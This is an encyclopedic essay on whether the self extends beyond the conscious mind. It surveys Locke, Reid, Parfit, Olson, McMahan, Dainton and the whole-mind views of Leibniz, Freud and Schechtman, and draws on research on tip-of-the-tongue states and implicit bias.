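# Whether the Self Is Confined to the Conscious Mind: Unconscious Processing, the Body and the Extended Mind in Accounts of Personal Identity

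## Which questions about the self are at issue

Personal identity is the area of philosophy that deals with what people are and what it takes for them to go on existing, including whether they survive death. One question is where a person's boundaries lie. Besides a conscious mind, a human being has a great deal of mental activity that never reaches awareness, a living body, and usually a phone or notebook full of things he or she would otherwise forget. Philosophers disagree about how much of this is the person and how much the person merely has or uses.

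An ordinary lapse of memory shows where accounts of the self disagree. A woman at a party tries to introduce a colleague and cannot remember his name, though she knows that she knows it. She runs through the alphabet, pictures his office door, then gives up and talks about something else. An hour later, while she is looking for her coat, the name comes to her.

Psychologists call her predicament a tip-of-the-tongue state, the feeling of being sure that one knows a word and is about to remember it. *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* (Cleary and Schwartz, 2025) reports that proper names bring it on more often than other words do. When the word comes back without a search, researchers call it a pop-up. In *Which Information Helps Resolve Recall Failures for Familiar People's Names?*, Serge Brédart (2018) gathered widely varying estimates of how often this happens: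 10 to 23% of failures in a study that relied on people's recollections, and 46 to 61%, depending on age, in a diary study. So pop-ups are common, but their exact frequency is uncertain. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some think that a break frees the person from an unproductive search. Others think that she happens to hear or think of a similar sound, which is enough to bring back the rest of the word.

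Suppose a woman has been trying to remember a name, and it comes to her while she is looking for her coat. It is natural to say that she found the name, since nobody else did, but her mind was on the coat. Something in her retrieved the name, and no experiment on memory settles by itself whether that something is part of her or a useful mechanism that she has, as she has a liver. The philosopher Rory Madden, in *Personal Identity and the Self*, points out that people sometimes use "self" for the very thing that they are and sometimes for something inside them, whether an important part, an inner controller or their own picture of themselves. A dispute about the self's boundaries needs the first sense, in which the self is the person. Otherwise "the self is the conscious mind" could be true just because someone had decided to use the word that way.

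### Four questions that people run together

Eric Olson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, lists many separate problems under that heading and complains that it is often unclear which one is being discussed. Four of them bear on the woman and her lost name.

There is no dominant answer to the question of what she consists of now. Philosophers have proposed that she is a biological organism, a thing made of the same matter as an organism but distinct from it, something like a brain, an immaterial soul, or a collection of mental states. A few hold that there is nothing that she is. An answer can also be true without being informative enough. Madden's example is "an inhabitant of the solar system", which is true of her but doesn't specify what her parts are or what changes she could survive. The boundary dispute belongs to this question because it is about whether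 the process that retrieved the name is one of her parts.

A different question is what makes someone at a later time the same person as someone at an earlier time. It is easy to confuse two kinds of sameness here, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguished using the example of billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike, but they are two balls. If someone paints one red, it no longer matches the ball it was yesterday, but it is still that ball. Being one and the same thing is numerical identity, and being alike, in any degree, is qualitative similarity. People confuse the two when they say that someone is "no longer the same person" since his accident, because he is numerically the same man and only his character has changed.

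Parfit's story of the Teletransporter shows why the distinction matters. The machine records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body, and builds an exact copy on Mars out of new matter. The copy seems to remember his life and is in every way just like him. Some readers think that he has travelled, and others that he has died and left a double. A later version of the machine leaves the original intact. Parfit can then talk to the man on Mars by video link, and when he pinches himself the other man feels nothing, so it seems that two different people can be exactly alike.

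(How we find out who is who is a separate matter again. As Olson notes, a court may rightly conclude from fingerprints that the accused is the burglar. But having the burglar's fingerprints is not what being the burglar consists in, since he could lose his fingers and survive.)

Another question is what kind of person someone is, which is what most people outside philosophy mean by "identity". Olson follows other philosophers in calling this the characterization question. It concerns the features that someone takes to define her, usually a small selection of those she has. Of two men who are both philosophers, parents and cyclists, one may define himself by his work and his children, and the other only by being a man and a cyclist. Someone can even define himself by a feature he lacks, as when a man convinced that he is Napoleon builds his sense of who he is around being an emperor. A person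 can gain or lose such features and still exist, so someone who says "that wasn't really me" after a bad evening seldom means that a different person was there.

The last question is what she has reason to care about. Suppose surgeons are about to move her brain into a stranger's head, and the resulting person will be in terrible pain unless she or the stranger pays a large sum beforehand. If both are entirely selfish, which of them should pay? The obvious answer is whichever of them will be the resulting person. Parfit rejected this answer. On his account, a person can have the same kind of concern for someone who is not numerically identical to her, provided that the right psychological links hold. Parfit (1987) admitted that, if he were about to be replaced by a replica, he would find it hard to believe that his prospects were about as good as ordinary survival, even though his theory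 implied it. Other philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks, defend the importance of identity itself.

These questions are largely independent. Someone could hold that the woman is a living animal and also that what she should care about is the future of her memories and character, which might continue in something other than that animal. The questions "Is the copy her?" and "Is the copy as good, for her, as waking up tomorrow?" may have different answers, and many arguments about uploading go wrong by treating an answer to one as an answer to both.

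### From Locke's person to psychological continuity

Most modern discussion starts from the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. He thought that one cannot say what makes a thing of some kind the same over time without first defining that kind, a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* traces through atoms, plants, animals and people. He therefore had to define "person", which he distinguished from "man". He argued that anyone who met a creature of human shape with no more reason than a cat would still call it a man, and that anyone who met a parrot that could reason and philosophize would call it a very intelligent parrot. Whether something is a man therefore depends on its shape and body. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke defines a person as an intelligent being that can reason and reflect, and that can think of itself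 as one thing existing at different times and places.

That definition provides a test of whether the woman is a person tonight, but not of which person she was last year. Locke answered the question of who she was in terms of consciousness, and many later writers took him to mean memory, so that she is whoever had the experiences she can now remember. As it stands, that cannot be right. Parfit observed that he could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he had certainly done so.

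Parfit repaired the memory account by appealing to overlapping chains of memories. A woman may remember nothing of a given Tuesday twenty years ago, but on the Wednesday she remembered some of the Tuesday, on the Thursday some of the Wednesday, and so on up to now. Memory is only one kind of direct link. An intention is also linked to the later act that carries it out, and a belief, desire or character trait forms a link when it persists. Parfit called these direct links *connectedness*. It comes in degrees, and he counted it as strong when the links over a day number at least half of those that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

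Strong connectedness and continuity need to be distinguished because numerical identity is transitive: if A is B, and B is C, then A is C. Strong connectedness is not transitive. The woman today is strongly connected to herself yesterday, who was strongly connected to herself the day before, and so on, but she is only weakly connected to herself at twenty. Since she is the same person who was twenty, her identity cannot consist in strong connectedness. As far as the logic goes, it can consist in continuity, because joining chains of strong connections end to end makes another such chain.

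Even so, Parfit did not equate continuity with identity. On what he called the psychological criterion, a later person is the earlier one if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no one else is also continuous with the earlier person. On the strict reading, the right kind of cause is the normal one, which includes the continued existence of the brain. On looser readings, any reliable cause is enough, or any cause at all. The traveller on Mars meets the condition about causes only on the looser readings.

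Continuity therefore adds to Locke's definition a relation across time and a broader list of things that can carry it. Many of these are outside awareness most of the time. The woman, for example, has believed for decades that Paris is in France but has hardly ever thought about it.

### Terms for what goes on in a person

A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is a dispositional state, because she has it even when it isn't active, such as when she is asleep. When someone asks her about France and she thinks "Paris", that thought is an occurrent state, because it is active now. Similarly, if she remembers a colleague's name only while collecting her coat after a party, she had the name dispositionally throughout the party, and it became occurrent when she remembered it. A related distinction is between a state, such as being angry, which passes, and a trait, such as being irritable,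 which is a lasting disposition to get angry.

An unconscious process happened in between, meaning one that shapes thought or behaviour but that the person cannot report while it happens. Ordinary talk depends on such processes. According to American Scientist's *Tip-of-the-Tongue States Yield Language Insights* (2008), people speak two to four words a second and make an error only about once in every thousand words, and no speaker can describe how she picks her words.

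The psychologist Lise Abrams and her student Lisa Merrill found some evidence of this. They asked general-knowledge questions until someone was stuck on a word, such as "biopsy", and then had that person name a picture. People who had just named a motorcycle were more likely to come up with "biopsy" than people who had named a helicopter. The researchers' explanation is that "motorcycle" activates the unspoken word "bike", which shares its first syllable with "biopsy". This is an inference, since nobody can observe that activation directly. Participants in such experiments may also notice the connection between the picture and the missing word. Brédart reports that in some studies a fair number did, though in one on people's names the results mostly held when the researchers counted only those who had noticed nothing. In that study a shared first syllable was not enough. "Helen Mirren" helped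 people recall "Helen Hunt", but "Alec Baldwin" did not help them recall "Alfred Hitchcock". If the same holds at parties, hearing a shared syllable would not have brought back the colleague's name, and somebody may have had to mention a namesake.

Interoception is the brain's sensing and regulation of the body's internal condition, such as heartbeat, hunger and temperature. People notice some of this, such as hunger, but mostly don't notice the small rise in heart rate that helps keep blood flowing to the head when they stand up.

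Whether any of this belongs to the person also depends on the distinction between a causal influence on the mind and a constitutive part of it. Flour is part of a loaf, but the oven's heat is not, even though there would be no bread without it. Coffee makes a tired driver alert, but nobody considers it part of her mind. Hunger is harder to place, and so is the process that found the name. Showing that the mind would work differently without them does not show that they are parts of it, because the mind would also work differently without the coffee.

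### Copies, and four views of the boundary

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. The level determines what the model leaves out. For example, it might include every nerve cell and connection but omit much of the chemistry inside each cell.

A partial upload would be a copy that reproduces some of the systems behind a person's mental life and omits or replaces others. It might have the woman's memories and way of talking but only a crude substitute for the signals her heart and stomach send to her brain. The boundaries of her self determine whether such a copy leaves out part of her or only something that used to affect her.

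There are four competing views of what we are. On the embodied part view, each of us is the conscious, thinking, controlling part of a human animal. On the whole-mind view, a person is the entire mind, including its dispositional states and unconscious processes. Animalism holds that each of us is a human animal, a living organism whose parts include a heart and a gut. On the extended self thesis, a person can include things outside the skin, such as a well-used notebook. This goes beyond the extended mind thesis, the claim that such things can be parts of someone's *mind* when used in the right way.

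## The view that a person is the conscious part of a human being

This view goes back to the chapter on identity that Locke added to the second edition of his *Essay* in 1694. Locke thought that consciousness comes with all thinking, because nobody can see, hear or want something without being aware of doing so. He also held that consciousness makes someone the person she is, so her self reaches exactly as far as her consciousness does. It includes any past acts she can be conscious of having done, and whatever she now feels and cares about as her own.

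Locke counted parts of the body as parts of the person only while the person is conscious of them. A man feels heat and cold in his hand and cares what happens to it, so the hand is part of him. If someone cuts it off, it is no more part of him than any other lump of matter. Locke then imagined a man losing his little finger and his consciousness going with it. The finger would then be the person, and would have to accept what the whole man did yesterday as its own actions. If the rest of the body lived on and acquired a separate consciousness, the finger would have no special concern for it and no responsibility for what it did.

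Locke wrote that if the soul of Socrates had thoughts and pleasures during sleep that the waking Socrates knew nothing about, the sleeper and the waker would be two persons. He compared punishing the waking Socrates for the sleeper's thoughts to punishing a man for what his twin did.

*Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Locke's claim that ideas in the memory are "actually no where" while nobody is perceiving them. For Locke, having an idea in memory just means being able to revive it. On this account, when the woman at the party could not produce the colleague's name she knew, her mind did not contain the name, only an ability to bring it back, which for an hour she could not use at will. Anyone who draws the boundary of the self around consciousness has to decide whether such an ability is inside it.

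### The officer who forgot his flogging

*Intransitivity and criteria of personal identity* (Pomona College, 2010) reprints a famous objection to Locke by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer and captures an enemy flag in his first campaign, when he still remembers the flogging. Late in life he is a general, and he remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the flogging. Locke's account implies that the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But it also implies that the general is not the boy, because his consciousness does not reach back to the flogging.

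Parfit's overlapping chains of memory remove the contradiction, because the general is linked to the officer and the officer to the boy. But this solution has a drawback for anyone attracted to Locke's original idea. The flogging is now part of the general's past even though he cannot remember it, so the self extends, at least over time, beyond what consciousness can reach.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reid himself went further and held that memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same person, and that nobody can explain personal identity in terms of anything else. A woman can remember her graduation only if she was there, so her memory is good evidence that she was there, but it does not make her the person who graduated.

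Even if the chains of psychological continuity work, they explain only what it takes for someone to go on existing. Olson (2015), in *What Does it Mean to Say That We Are Animals?*, complains that most defenders of this view say little about what sort of thing a person is. He thinks their view seems plausible in stories about brain transplants partly because nobody makes them answer that question.

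### The animal in the chair

Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, argues that a person is a human animal. Suppose a woman is sitting in a chair and thinking. There is a human animal in the chair, and it is thinking. She is the only thinking being in the chair, so she is that animal.

Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and Olson argues that each is costly to give up. One could deny that there are any animals, perhaps on the grounds that nothing survives the loss of any of its parts and organisms lose theirs constantly. But that would also rule out most of the other things she might be. One could deny that animals think, but then one has to explain what stops a human animal with a healthy brain from using it. (The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker has tried to explain this. He argues that only things that persist by psychological continuity can have mental states,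 and organisms do not persist that way.)

The remaining option is to say that there are two thinkers in the chair, the woman and the animal, with all the same thoughts. Olson asks how she could know which of them she is, since the animal has the same reasons she has for believing that it is the person. The animal would also satisfy Locke's definition of a person. Philosophers call this the too many thinkers problem.

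Animalism has an awkward consequence of its own. A human animal starts out as an embryo with no mental life and may end up in a vegetative state, so it can persist without psychological continuity. Psychological continuity is not enough for it to persist, either. If surgeons moved the woman's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, into another head, they would have moved an organ from one animal to another. She would stay behind without a cerebrum, and someone else would wake up convinced of being her. Olson accepts this because he finds the alternatives harder to believe.

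### Parfit's operations

Parfit at first had no strong objection to the idea that we are human beings. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, he found it acceptable to say that being a person is a phase in a human being's existence, as being a child is. In 2012 he argued instead that we are not animals, drawing on the work of the American philosopher Jeff McMahan and using imagined operations to make his case.

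In Transplanted Head, Parfit has a fatally diseased body and the philosopher Bernard Williams has a fatally diseased brain, so surgeons graft Parfit's head onto the rest of Williams. A visitor who knows both men sees Parfit's head on the pillow and has a long conversation with the patient. If a nurse then lifted the blankets and showed that the body was Williams's, the visitor would still think he had been talking to Parfit. Williams, who believed that persons are bodies, would have had to say that the patient was Williams and was mistaken about who he was.

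Olson argues that nearly everyone sides with the visitor because, in real life, whoever has a person's psychology also has that person's body. On his account, we therefore treat psychology as conclusive evidence of who someone is, and go wrong in an imaginary case where the two are separated. Parfit replied that a defender of any silly theory could say the same, such as the theory that people are the same if and only if their fingerprints match. If a surgeon reshaped a man's fingertips, we would all think he was still there, and it would be feeble to answer that we think so only because brains and fingerprints normally go together. Parfit is right that rival theories have to be compared where they disagree, but that doesn't settle whether our reactions to such strange cases are reliable.

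An animalist could say that the animal goes with its head. To block this, Parfit supposed that the surgeons leave his brain stem, the lower part of the brain, in his old body, where it keeps the heart and lungs going. That body would then still be a living, unconscious animal, and it would be odd to call it a new animal.

In Surviving Head, there is no second body. Surgeons keep the head alive on a machine, and the visitor can still talk to Parfit, but what is on the pillow no longer seems to be an animal. In Surviving Cerebrum, surgeons keep only the cerebrum alive. Equipment detects the brain activity in certain voluntary mental acts and turns it into words, and other equipment delivers replies. The being in the vat seems to remember Parfit's life and starts dictating the rest of his unfinished book.

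This conscious being poses a problem for animalists. If it did not exist before the operation, the surgeons created a thinker just by cutting away the surrounding tissue, and they will destroy it if they later transplant the cerebrum into a new head. If it existed all along, every thinking animal has another thinker inside it. In *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*, Olson (2015) calls this the thinking-parts problem and admits that it looks as worrying as the one he had raised for non-animalists.

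Parfit's solution, the embodied part view, was that a person is the part of a human animal that does its thinking. The animal thinks by having this part, just as it digests by having a stomach, and having a stomach doesn't mean there are too many digesters. The person in the vat therefore used to be part of one animal and may later be part of another. Parfit also appealed to a principle of Olson's, that if two things think a person's thoughts and one of them relies on something else to do its thinking, the person is the one that thinks on its own. The animal relies on its cerebrum to think, while the being in the vat thinks without the animal, so the principle implies that the person is the being in the vat.

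McMahan calls his version the embodied mind account. According to his criterion, which McGee (2016) quotes in *We Are Human Beings*, a person continues to exist as long as the regions of the brain that give rise to consciousness continue to exist and work at some minimal level. The criterion doesn't require memory, so Reid's general would be the same person as the boy simply because he has the same working brain.

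McMahan concludes from this view that destroying an early embryo kills a human organism but not one of us, and that a patient in a permanent vegetative state has already died, though the organism lives on. Parfit thought that ordinary people sometimes agree. Nancy Cruzan, an American woman, spent seven years in a vegetative state before a court ruling let her parents have her feeding tube removed. Their inscription on her gravestone gives 1983, when her cerebrum failed, as the year she "departed", and 1990 as the year she was "at peace".

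McMahan also argues from a real case, the conjoined twins Abigail and Brittany Hensel, who have two heads on what looks like one body. If they are two persons but one organism, at least one of them is not an organism, and the rest of us are presumably the same kind of thing as they are. McGee counts two organisms that have not fully separated, because each twin has her own heart, stomach and spine and controls one side of the body. That seems a fair description of the Hensels. McMahan also imagines twins who share everything below the neck. McGee suggests that we could call them one person with two heads, but this would be hard to maintain if the heads disagreed with each other.

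### Consciousness without memory or character

Other philosophers define the self by experience alone. In the London Review of Books in 1996, the British philosopher Galen Strawson wrote that people ordinarily think of the self as a mental presence that has experiences and is distinct from those experiences and from stored beliefs, memories and character traits. He argued that someone can have a vivid sense of such a self without thinking that it has a personality or lasts very long.

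Strawson's evidence is mostly his own introspection. When he thinks, he finds brief stretches of consciousness with gaps between them, "a series of comings-to". Thinking in January about a lecture he had to give in March made him anxious, but he had no sense that the self he was then aware of would be the one giving it. He allowed that other people may be different and that he may have been generalizing rashly from his own case. He also acknowledged that it may be impossible to determine whether the gaps are there when nobody is looking for them. Even if he is right about how his mental life feels, the self that has it may last longer than it seems to. Dainton (2015), in *From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves*, reports that Strawson later held that subjects of experience really do last only a fraction of a second.

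In *The Phenomenal Self*, Barry Dainton, another British philosopher, tries to explain how a self can last a lifetime, starting from the continuity of a stream of consciousness from one moment to the next. He thinks we can easily imagine surviving the most drastic psychological changes as long as the stream continues. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes another of his cases, in which non-biological devices take over the work of a person's cells while she stays conscious. Dainton concludes that she would survive but would no longer be an animal.

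Dreamless sleep is a serious difficulty for this view. If a person were her stream of consciousness, she would stop existing every night and someone new would wake up each morning. Locke avoided this problem by holding that the same consciousness can take in yesterday's actions, "with a long or a short sleep between". Dainton cannot rely on memory to explain how a person survives the night, because he has argued that people can survive without that kind of psychological continuity.

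Dainton therefore requires only that a person be able to be conscious. A woman in dreamless sleep has no experiences, but she has capacities that would produce some if, say, an alarm went off. On Dainton's C-theory she is a system of such capacities, and two capacities belong to the same person if they can contribute to one unified stream of consciousness. Her potential for consciousness must also be unbroken over time. Dainton compares it to the electrified rail on a railway, which can be live from one point to another whether it is a single long piece or several laid end to end. He thinks she would survive even if something very rapidly replaced her neurons with duplicates, as long as that potential was never interrupted.

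The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a great many people have roughly the same range of possible experiences, so this range cannot determine which of them in the morning is the one who fell asleep. Dainton can answer by appealing to unbroken potential, since the woman's capacities last night and her neighbour's this morning could not have produced one stream of consciousness. But then her identity depends on something that continues while she is unconscious. Like Locke with his powers to revive ideas, Dainton has included a disposition in the self. He admits only capacities for experience, however, so the woman's ability to have the name come to mind could be part of her while the search that produces it is not.

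### Does the brain think?

Parfit expected people to object that a person can't be something four inches tall that weighs three pounds. He answered that we already speak loosely about ourselves. A man says that he has been splashed with mud when the mud is only on his trousers, and he can say in the same way that he weighs 160 pounds because his body does.

To explain how a person could know which thinker she is, Parfit proposed using "Inner-I" for the part that directly does the thinking and "Outer-I" for the animal, which thinks only by having that part. A man and his replica on Mars have separate trains of thought, and each can be wrong about which man he is. The animal and its thinking part share one train of thought, just as there is one sneeze when an animal sneezes with its nose. "Inner-I" refers to the direct thinker of the thought it occurs in, so there is no second thinker who could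 get it wrong.

McGee replies that words have the meanings people have given them, and that no dictionary lists these two senses of "I". So Parfit is recommending a new usage rather than reporting an ambiguity. This may well be true, but it does not much weaken Parfit's view, because he could set the word aside and ask which thing does the thinking.

McGee, following the philosopher Peter Hacker, holds that the brain enables a human being to think. Nobody can walk without a brain either, but we don't say that the brain walks. We judge whether someone is thinking or in pain by what she says and does, and we would reject a brain scan that suggested she was in pain if she sincerely denied it. McGee concludes that the whole human being thinks. He says that a brain in a jar might for a while exercise some of the abilities that a human being had acquired, but that nobody could teach a brain those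 abilities from birth.

This last point is probably true, but it concerns how the abilities arose, and the body might have produced them without being part of them, as an oven produces a loaf. Cheung (2023), in *Holism, Narrative, and Paradox*, similarly complains that McMahan separates the person from an organism on which she depends. McMahan can accept this dependence without counting the organism as part of the person.

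McGee's argument about imaginary transplants is harder to dismiss. He thinks that our concept of a person includes both bodily and psychological identity because the two ordinarily go together, and that an imaginary operation shows only how we might change the concept if such operations became common. Suppose that surgeons move only Parfit's cerebrum into Williams's head, and that the patient looks, sounds and sprints like Williams and has Williams's hot temper. McGee suggests that we might then call him a hybrid, neither Parfit nor Williams. But he concedes that nobody would be tempted to say that the patient is simply Williams, which is what animalists like Olson must say.

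### Pickled brains

Olson's objections go further, because he accepts the imaginary cases and argues that the embodied part view conflicts with psychological continuity, including Parfit's own version of it. Parfit's version uses the strict reading of his criterion, on which the continuity has to come from having enough of the same brain. Someone who has both unique continuity with Parfit and enough of his brain is Parfit, someone who has neither is not, and in every other case there is no answer.

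Olson finds a contradiction in this criterion. Suppose that surgeons put each half of Parfit's brain into a different head and wipe one half clean. The man with the intact half meets both conditions, so he is Parfit. The man with the wiped half is a different man, so he is definitely not Parfit. But he has enough of Parfit's brain without the psychology, and the criterion gives no answer about whether such a man is Parfit. Olson can restore consistency by saying that anyone who fails either condition is not Parfit, but this eliminates most of the indeterminate cases that Parfit believed in.

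Repairing the criterion does not solve a simpler problem. A brain exists in the womb before it can support any mental activity, and someone could preserve it in formaldehyde after death. If the woman is her brain, she was once the embryonic organ and could become the preserved one, with no psychological continuity in either case. So either she can persist without psychological continuity or she is not her brain.

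Parfit could avoid saying that a person is her brain. He suggested that a person stands to her cerebrum roughly as an animal stands to its body. Olson takes this to mean that there is a "functioning brain", made of the same matter as the brain, that stops existing when the brain can no longer support thought. He sees no better reason to believe in that than in a "waking brain" that stops existing whenever she falls asleep, or a sober brain that stops existing when she starts drinking. If all of these exist, there are far more thinkers in her head than the two that Parfit set out to reduce to one.

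McMahan's criterion seems open to the same objection, since it also requires the brain to keep working. Dainton can answer it better, because he says that the system of capacities is less than a whole brain. But he leaves open whether the system is some of the brain's neural systems or a property of them. If it is the neural systems, one could presumably pickle those too. If it is a property, then a person is, strangely, something that a brain has.

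Olson thinks Parfit could avoid this problem by treating persons as temporal parts of brains. The woman would then be the stretch of her brain's existence during which it works, just as a childhood is a stretch of a life. Or Parfit could accept that she might end up in a jar, and fall back on his older claim that numerical identity is not what we have reason to care about.

### One part or several

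Parfit described us as the conscious, thinking, controlling parts of human beings, as if these words picked out one thing. Olson asks what would make something belong to that part. The likeliest rule is that a thinker consists of exactly those things that play a direct role in its thinking, which excludes feet. But different neurons play a direct role when someone pictures a face and when she tries to remember the name that goes with it. By the same rule, the thing that pictures the face is not the thing that tries to remember the name, and a human being contains many specialized thinkers, none of which is a person.

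Dainton's theory offers a reply, because it groups capacities by whether they can contribute to the same stream of consciousness. The woman at the party can, in a single experience, picture her colleague's face and be aware that she cannot recall his name, so both capacities are hers. Dainton accepts that a completely isolated capacity, with its own stream of consciousness, would be a separate subject.

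This gives the conscious part some unity, but what it unifies need not think or control anything. Dainton argues that there could be a subject with only a single simple kind of sensation, and his reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that even an ordinary self, on Dainton's account, has no motives and starts no actions. The brain stem, on the other hand, regulates heartbeat and breathing without being conscious. Parfit accepted that it could be left behind in the old body, so he cannot have meant that whatever controls a human being is part of the person.

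The brain stem may be indispensable, however. McGee cites work by Björn Merker and by Alan Shewmon and colleagues on children who were born without a cerebral cortex but seem to be conscious. Such cases led Merker to think that the brain stem is part of what makes up the conscious state. If he is right, Parfit's surgeons might leave some consciousness behind. Parfit could have them take more of the brain, but they would then be taking a part that also runs the heart and lungs.

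An even bigger problem is that the operations move a good deal of unconscious processing along with consciousness. The being in the vat persuades us that it is Parfit because it remembers his life and can finish his book. To do this it has to find names and choose words, which speakers do without knowing how. Our reactions to the operations therefore cannot show that only the conscious part is the person. If the embodied part includes everything needed to dictate a book, it includes the unconscious processing that found the colleague's name. If it includes only what is conscious, the part that is supposed to be Parfit could not finish a sentence without help from something that is not him.

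## The view that a person is the whole mind, conscious and unconscious

The simplest way out of this difficulty is the whole-mind view, which counts the unconscious processing as part of the person.

The main argument for this view starts from how little anyone is conscious of at one time. While the woman at the party looks for her coat, she is aware of a crowded rack, a smell of damp wool and some impatience to get home. The man searching beside her could be having almost the same experience. But she speaks Portuguese, loves her brother and intends to resign in the spring, though she isn't thinking about any of this, and none of it is true of him. If she were only her present consciousness, these things would not be part of her while she looked for her coat, and almost nothing would distinguish her from the man.

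At any given moment, nearly all of a person's beliefs, skills, attachments and plans are dispositional. A surgeon in dreamless sleep, for example, still knows how to operate. These dispositions are also most of what makes one person different from another.

It doesn't by itself follow that such states are parts of a person. The woman's birthplace also distinguishes her from the man, and it is not part of her. McMahan, who holds that a person is the regions of the brain that give rise to consciousness, could also say that knowing Portuguese is an ability of those regions, just as salt has the ability to dissolve even while it is in the jar. He could then account for her dispositions without adding anything to her. But this works only for abilities that depend on the regions he has picked out. If some of her Portuguese depended on other tissue, a surgeon who removed that tissue would, on his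 account, take away none of her, whereas defenders of the whole-mind view think the surgeon would take away some of her. The argument is strongest against someone like Strawson, who leaves stored beliefs and memories out of the self altogether.

### Leibniz, Freud and Schechtman

In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a long reply to Locke written in the first years of the eighteenth century, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz denied that people perceive only what they notice. Someone who lives beside a watermill stops noticing the sound. Someone on a beach hears the roar of the sea, and Leibniz argued that this person must perceive each wave a little, because a hundred thousand nothings cannot add up to something. He called these unnoticed experiences minute perceptions. The argument is not conclusive, since a thousand grains of sand can tip a pair of scales that one grain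 leaves level. Each wave must affect the ear, but perhaps nobody perceives anything until the effects have added up.

Leibniz also thought that minute perceptions preserve traces of whatever has happened to someone, and that these traces make him the same individual even if he remembers none of it. On this account, Reid's general still carries traces of being flogged as a boy, though he has forgotten it.

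Sigmund Freud used the argument from dispositions. In his 1915 essay *The Unconscious*, he pointed out that most of what people know is latent at any given moment, though they can usually bring it to mind. He was more interested in repressed wishes and memories, which he thought people actively keep out of awareness and which come out in dreams and symptoms. Locke had treated the sleeping and the waking Socrates as two persons. Freud considered a similar idea, that unconscious states belong to a second consciousness inside the same human being, and rejected it. In 1925 he wrote that people have to take responsibility for the wicked impulses in their dreams, because those impulses are part of the dreamer's own being unless alien spirits put them there. Freud's evidence for repression was weak, since it came largely from his interpretations of his own patients, but his point about latent knowledge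 doesn't depend on it.

The American philosopher Marya Schechtman brought repression into the modern debate about identity. Beck (2013), in *The Misunderstandings of the Self-Understanding View*, quotes her complaint, from a 2005 paper, that theories of psychological continuity cannot attribute dispositional or repressed states to a person, though these seem to contribute to identity as much as conscious ones do. She also thought that such theories miss a distinction. Suppose that two women were each bitten by a dog in childhood and neither remembers it. One is at ease with dogs. The other has repressed the memory and crosses the road to avoid them without knowing why. Schechtman wanted a theory on which the bite still affects the second woman's life but not the first's. She proposed that an unconscious experience or desire belongs to a person if we have to suppose it exists to make sense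 of her life.

Beck replies that continuity theorists never excluded such states, since the lasting beliefs in Parfit's chains are themselves dispositional. A continuity theorist can also easily describe the difference between the two women, because the bite still affects only one of them. Beck then objects to Schechtman's own test. Nobody needs the forgotten bite to make sense of the first woman's life, so the test implies that the experience is not hers, although the dog did bite her.

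Beck seems right about this, but his reply does not refute Schechtman's main point. They agree that unconscious states help make someone the person she is, but disagree about whether causal or intelligible connections make those states hers.

### A prejudice that its owner rejects

It is harder to accept an unconscious state as part of oneself when one finds it repugnant than when it is fairly innocent, as with a forgotten dog bite. The Brains Blog's *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* describes a woman called Jo who sincerely denies that black people are untrustworthy but unconsciously believes that they are.

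Psychologists look for such attitudes with indirect measures, which don't require people to know what the researchers are measuring. In the best known, the Implicit Association Test, a person uses two keys to sort faces and words as fast as she can. If she is quicker when black faces share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words, the researchers infer that she associates black faces with unpleasantness. How unconscious such associations are is disputed, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* calls them only "relatively" unconscious.

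Whether the prejudice belongs to Jo is a version of a question that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt revived in 1971. In *Reasons and Passions*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon credits him with renewing interest in when a mental state "belongs" to a person. Frankfurt imagined a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug, but he also wants that desire not to move him to act. In Frankfurt's view, the addict has identified himself with the second desire, and when he gives in, the force that moves him is not his own. On this view, only the desires that a person endorses are fully hers. Jo would reject her prejudice as the addict rejects his craving, so it would occur in her mind without being fully hers.

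Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, use the example of Huckleberry Finn to argue against views like Frankfurt's, on which a motive that a person doesn't endorse is not fully their own. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery because he can see that Jim is a human being like himself, though he believes that he is doing wrong by stealing someone's property. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia. Arpaly and Schroeder call Huck's case inverse akrasia, because his judgement is a worse guide than the sympathy he acts on. Since Huck doesn't endorse that sympathy, a view like Frankfurt's implies that the good deed is not fully his. Arpaly and Schroeder think that this is plainly wrong and that Huck deserves praise for the deed.

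In their alternative, the whole-self theory, conscious reflection has no special authority over what counts as the person. The better an act's motives fit into someone's personality as a whole, the more praise or blame she deserves for it. A motive fits well if it is deep and doesn't conflict with her other deep beliefs and desires. If Jo's prejudice only slows her fingers in a sorting test and conflicts with everything else she cares about, it reflects on her very little. But it reflects on her a good deal if it determines whom she trusts with her house keys, whatever she says about it.

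Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, changes the story so that Huck overcomes his sympathy and hands Jim over. Huck is now following a moral opinion that he absorbed from his society, against what he most deeply cares about. We would still blame him. Rudy-Hiller concludes that blame doesn't depend on whether an act expresses someone's real self, and that philosophers should stop talking about real selves when they discuss responsibility. This is a strong objection to theories such as Chandra Sripada's, on which a person's real self consists only of what she cares about. It is a weaker objection to Arpaly and Schroeder's whole-self theory, because Huck's bad opinion is also a state of his mind. They would have to blame him somewhat less than a boy who handed Jim over without misgivings, but that seems right.

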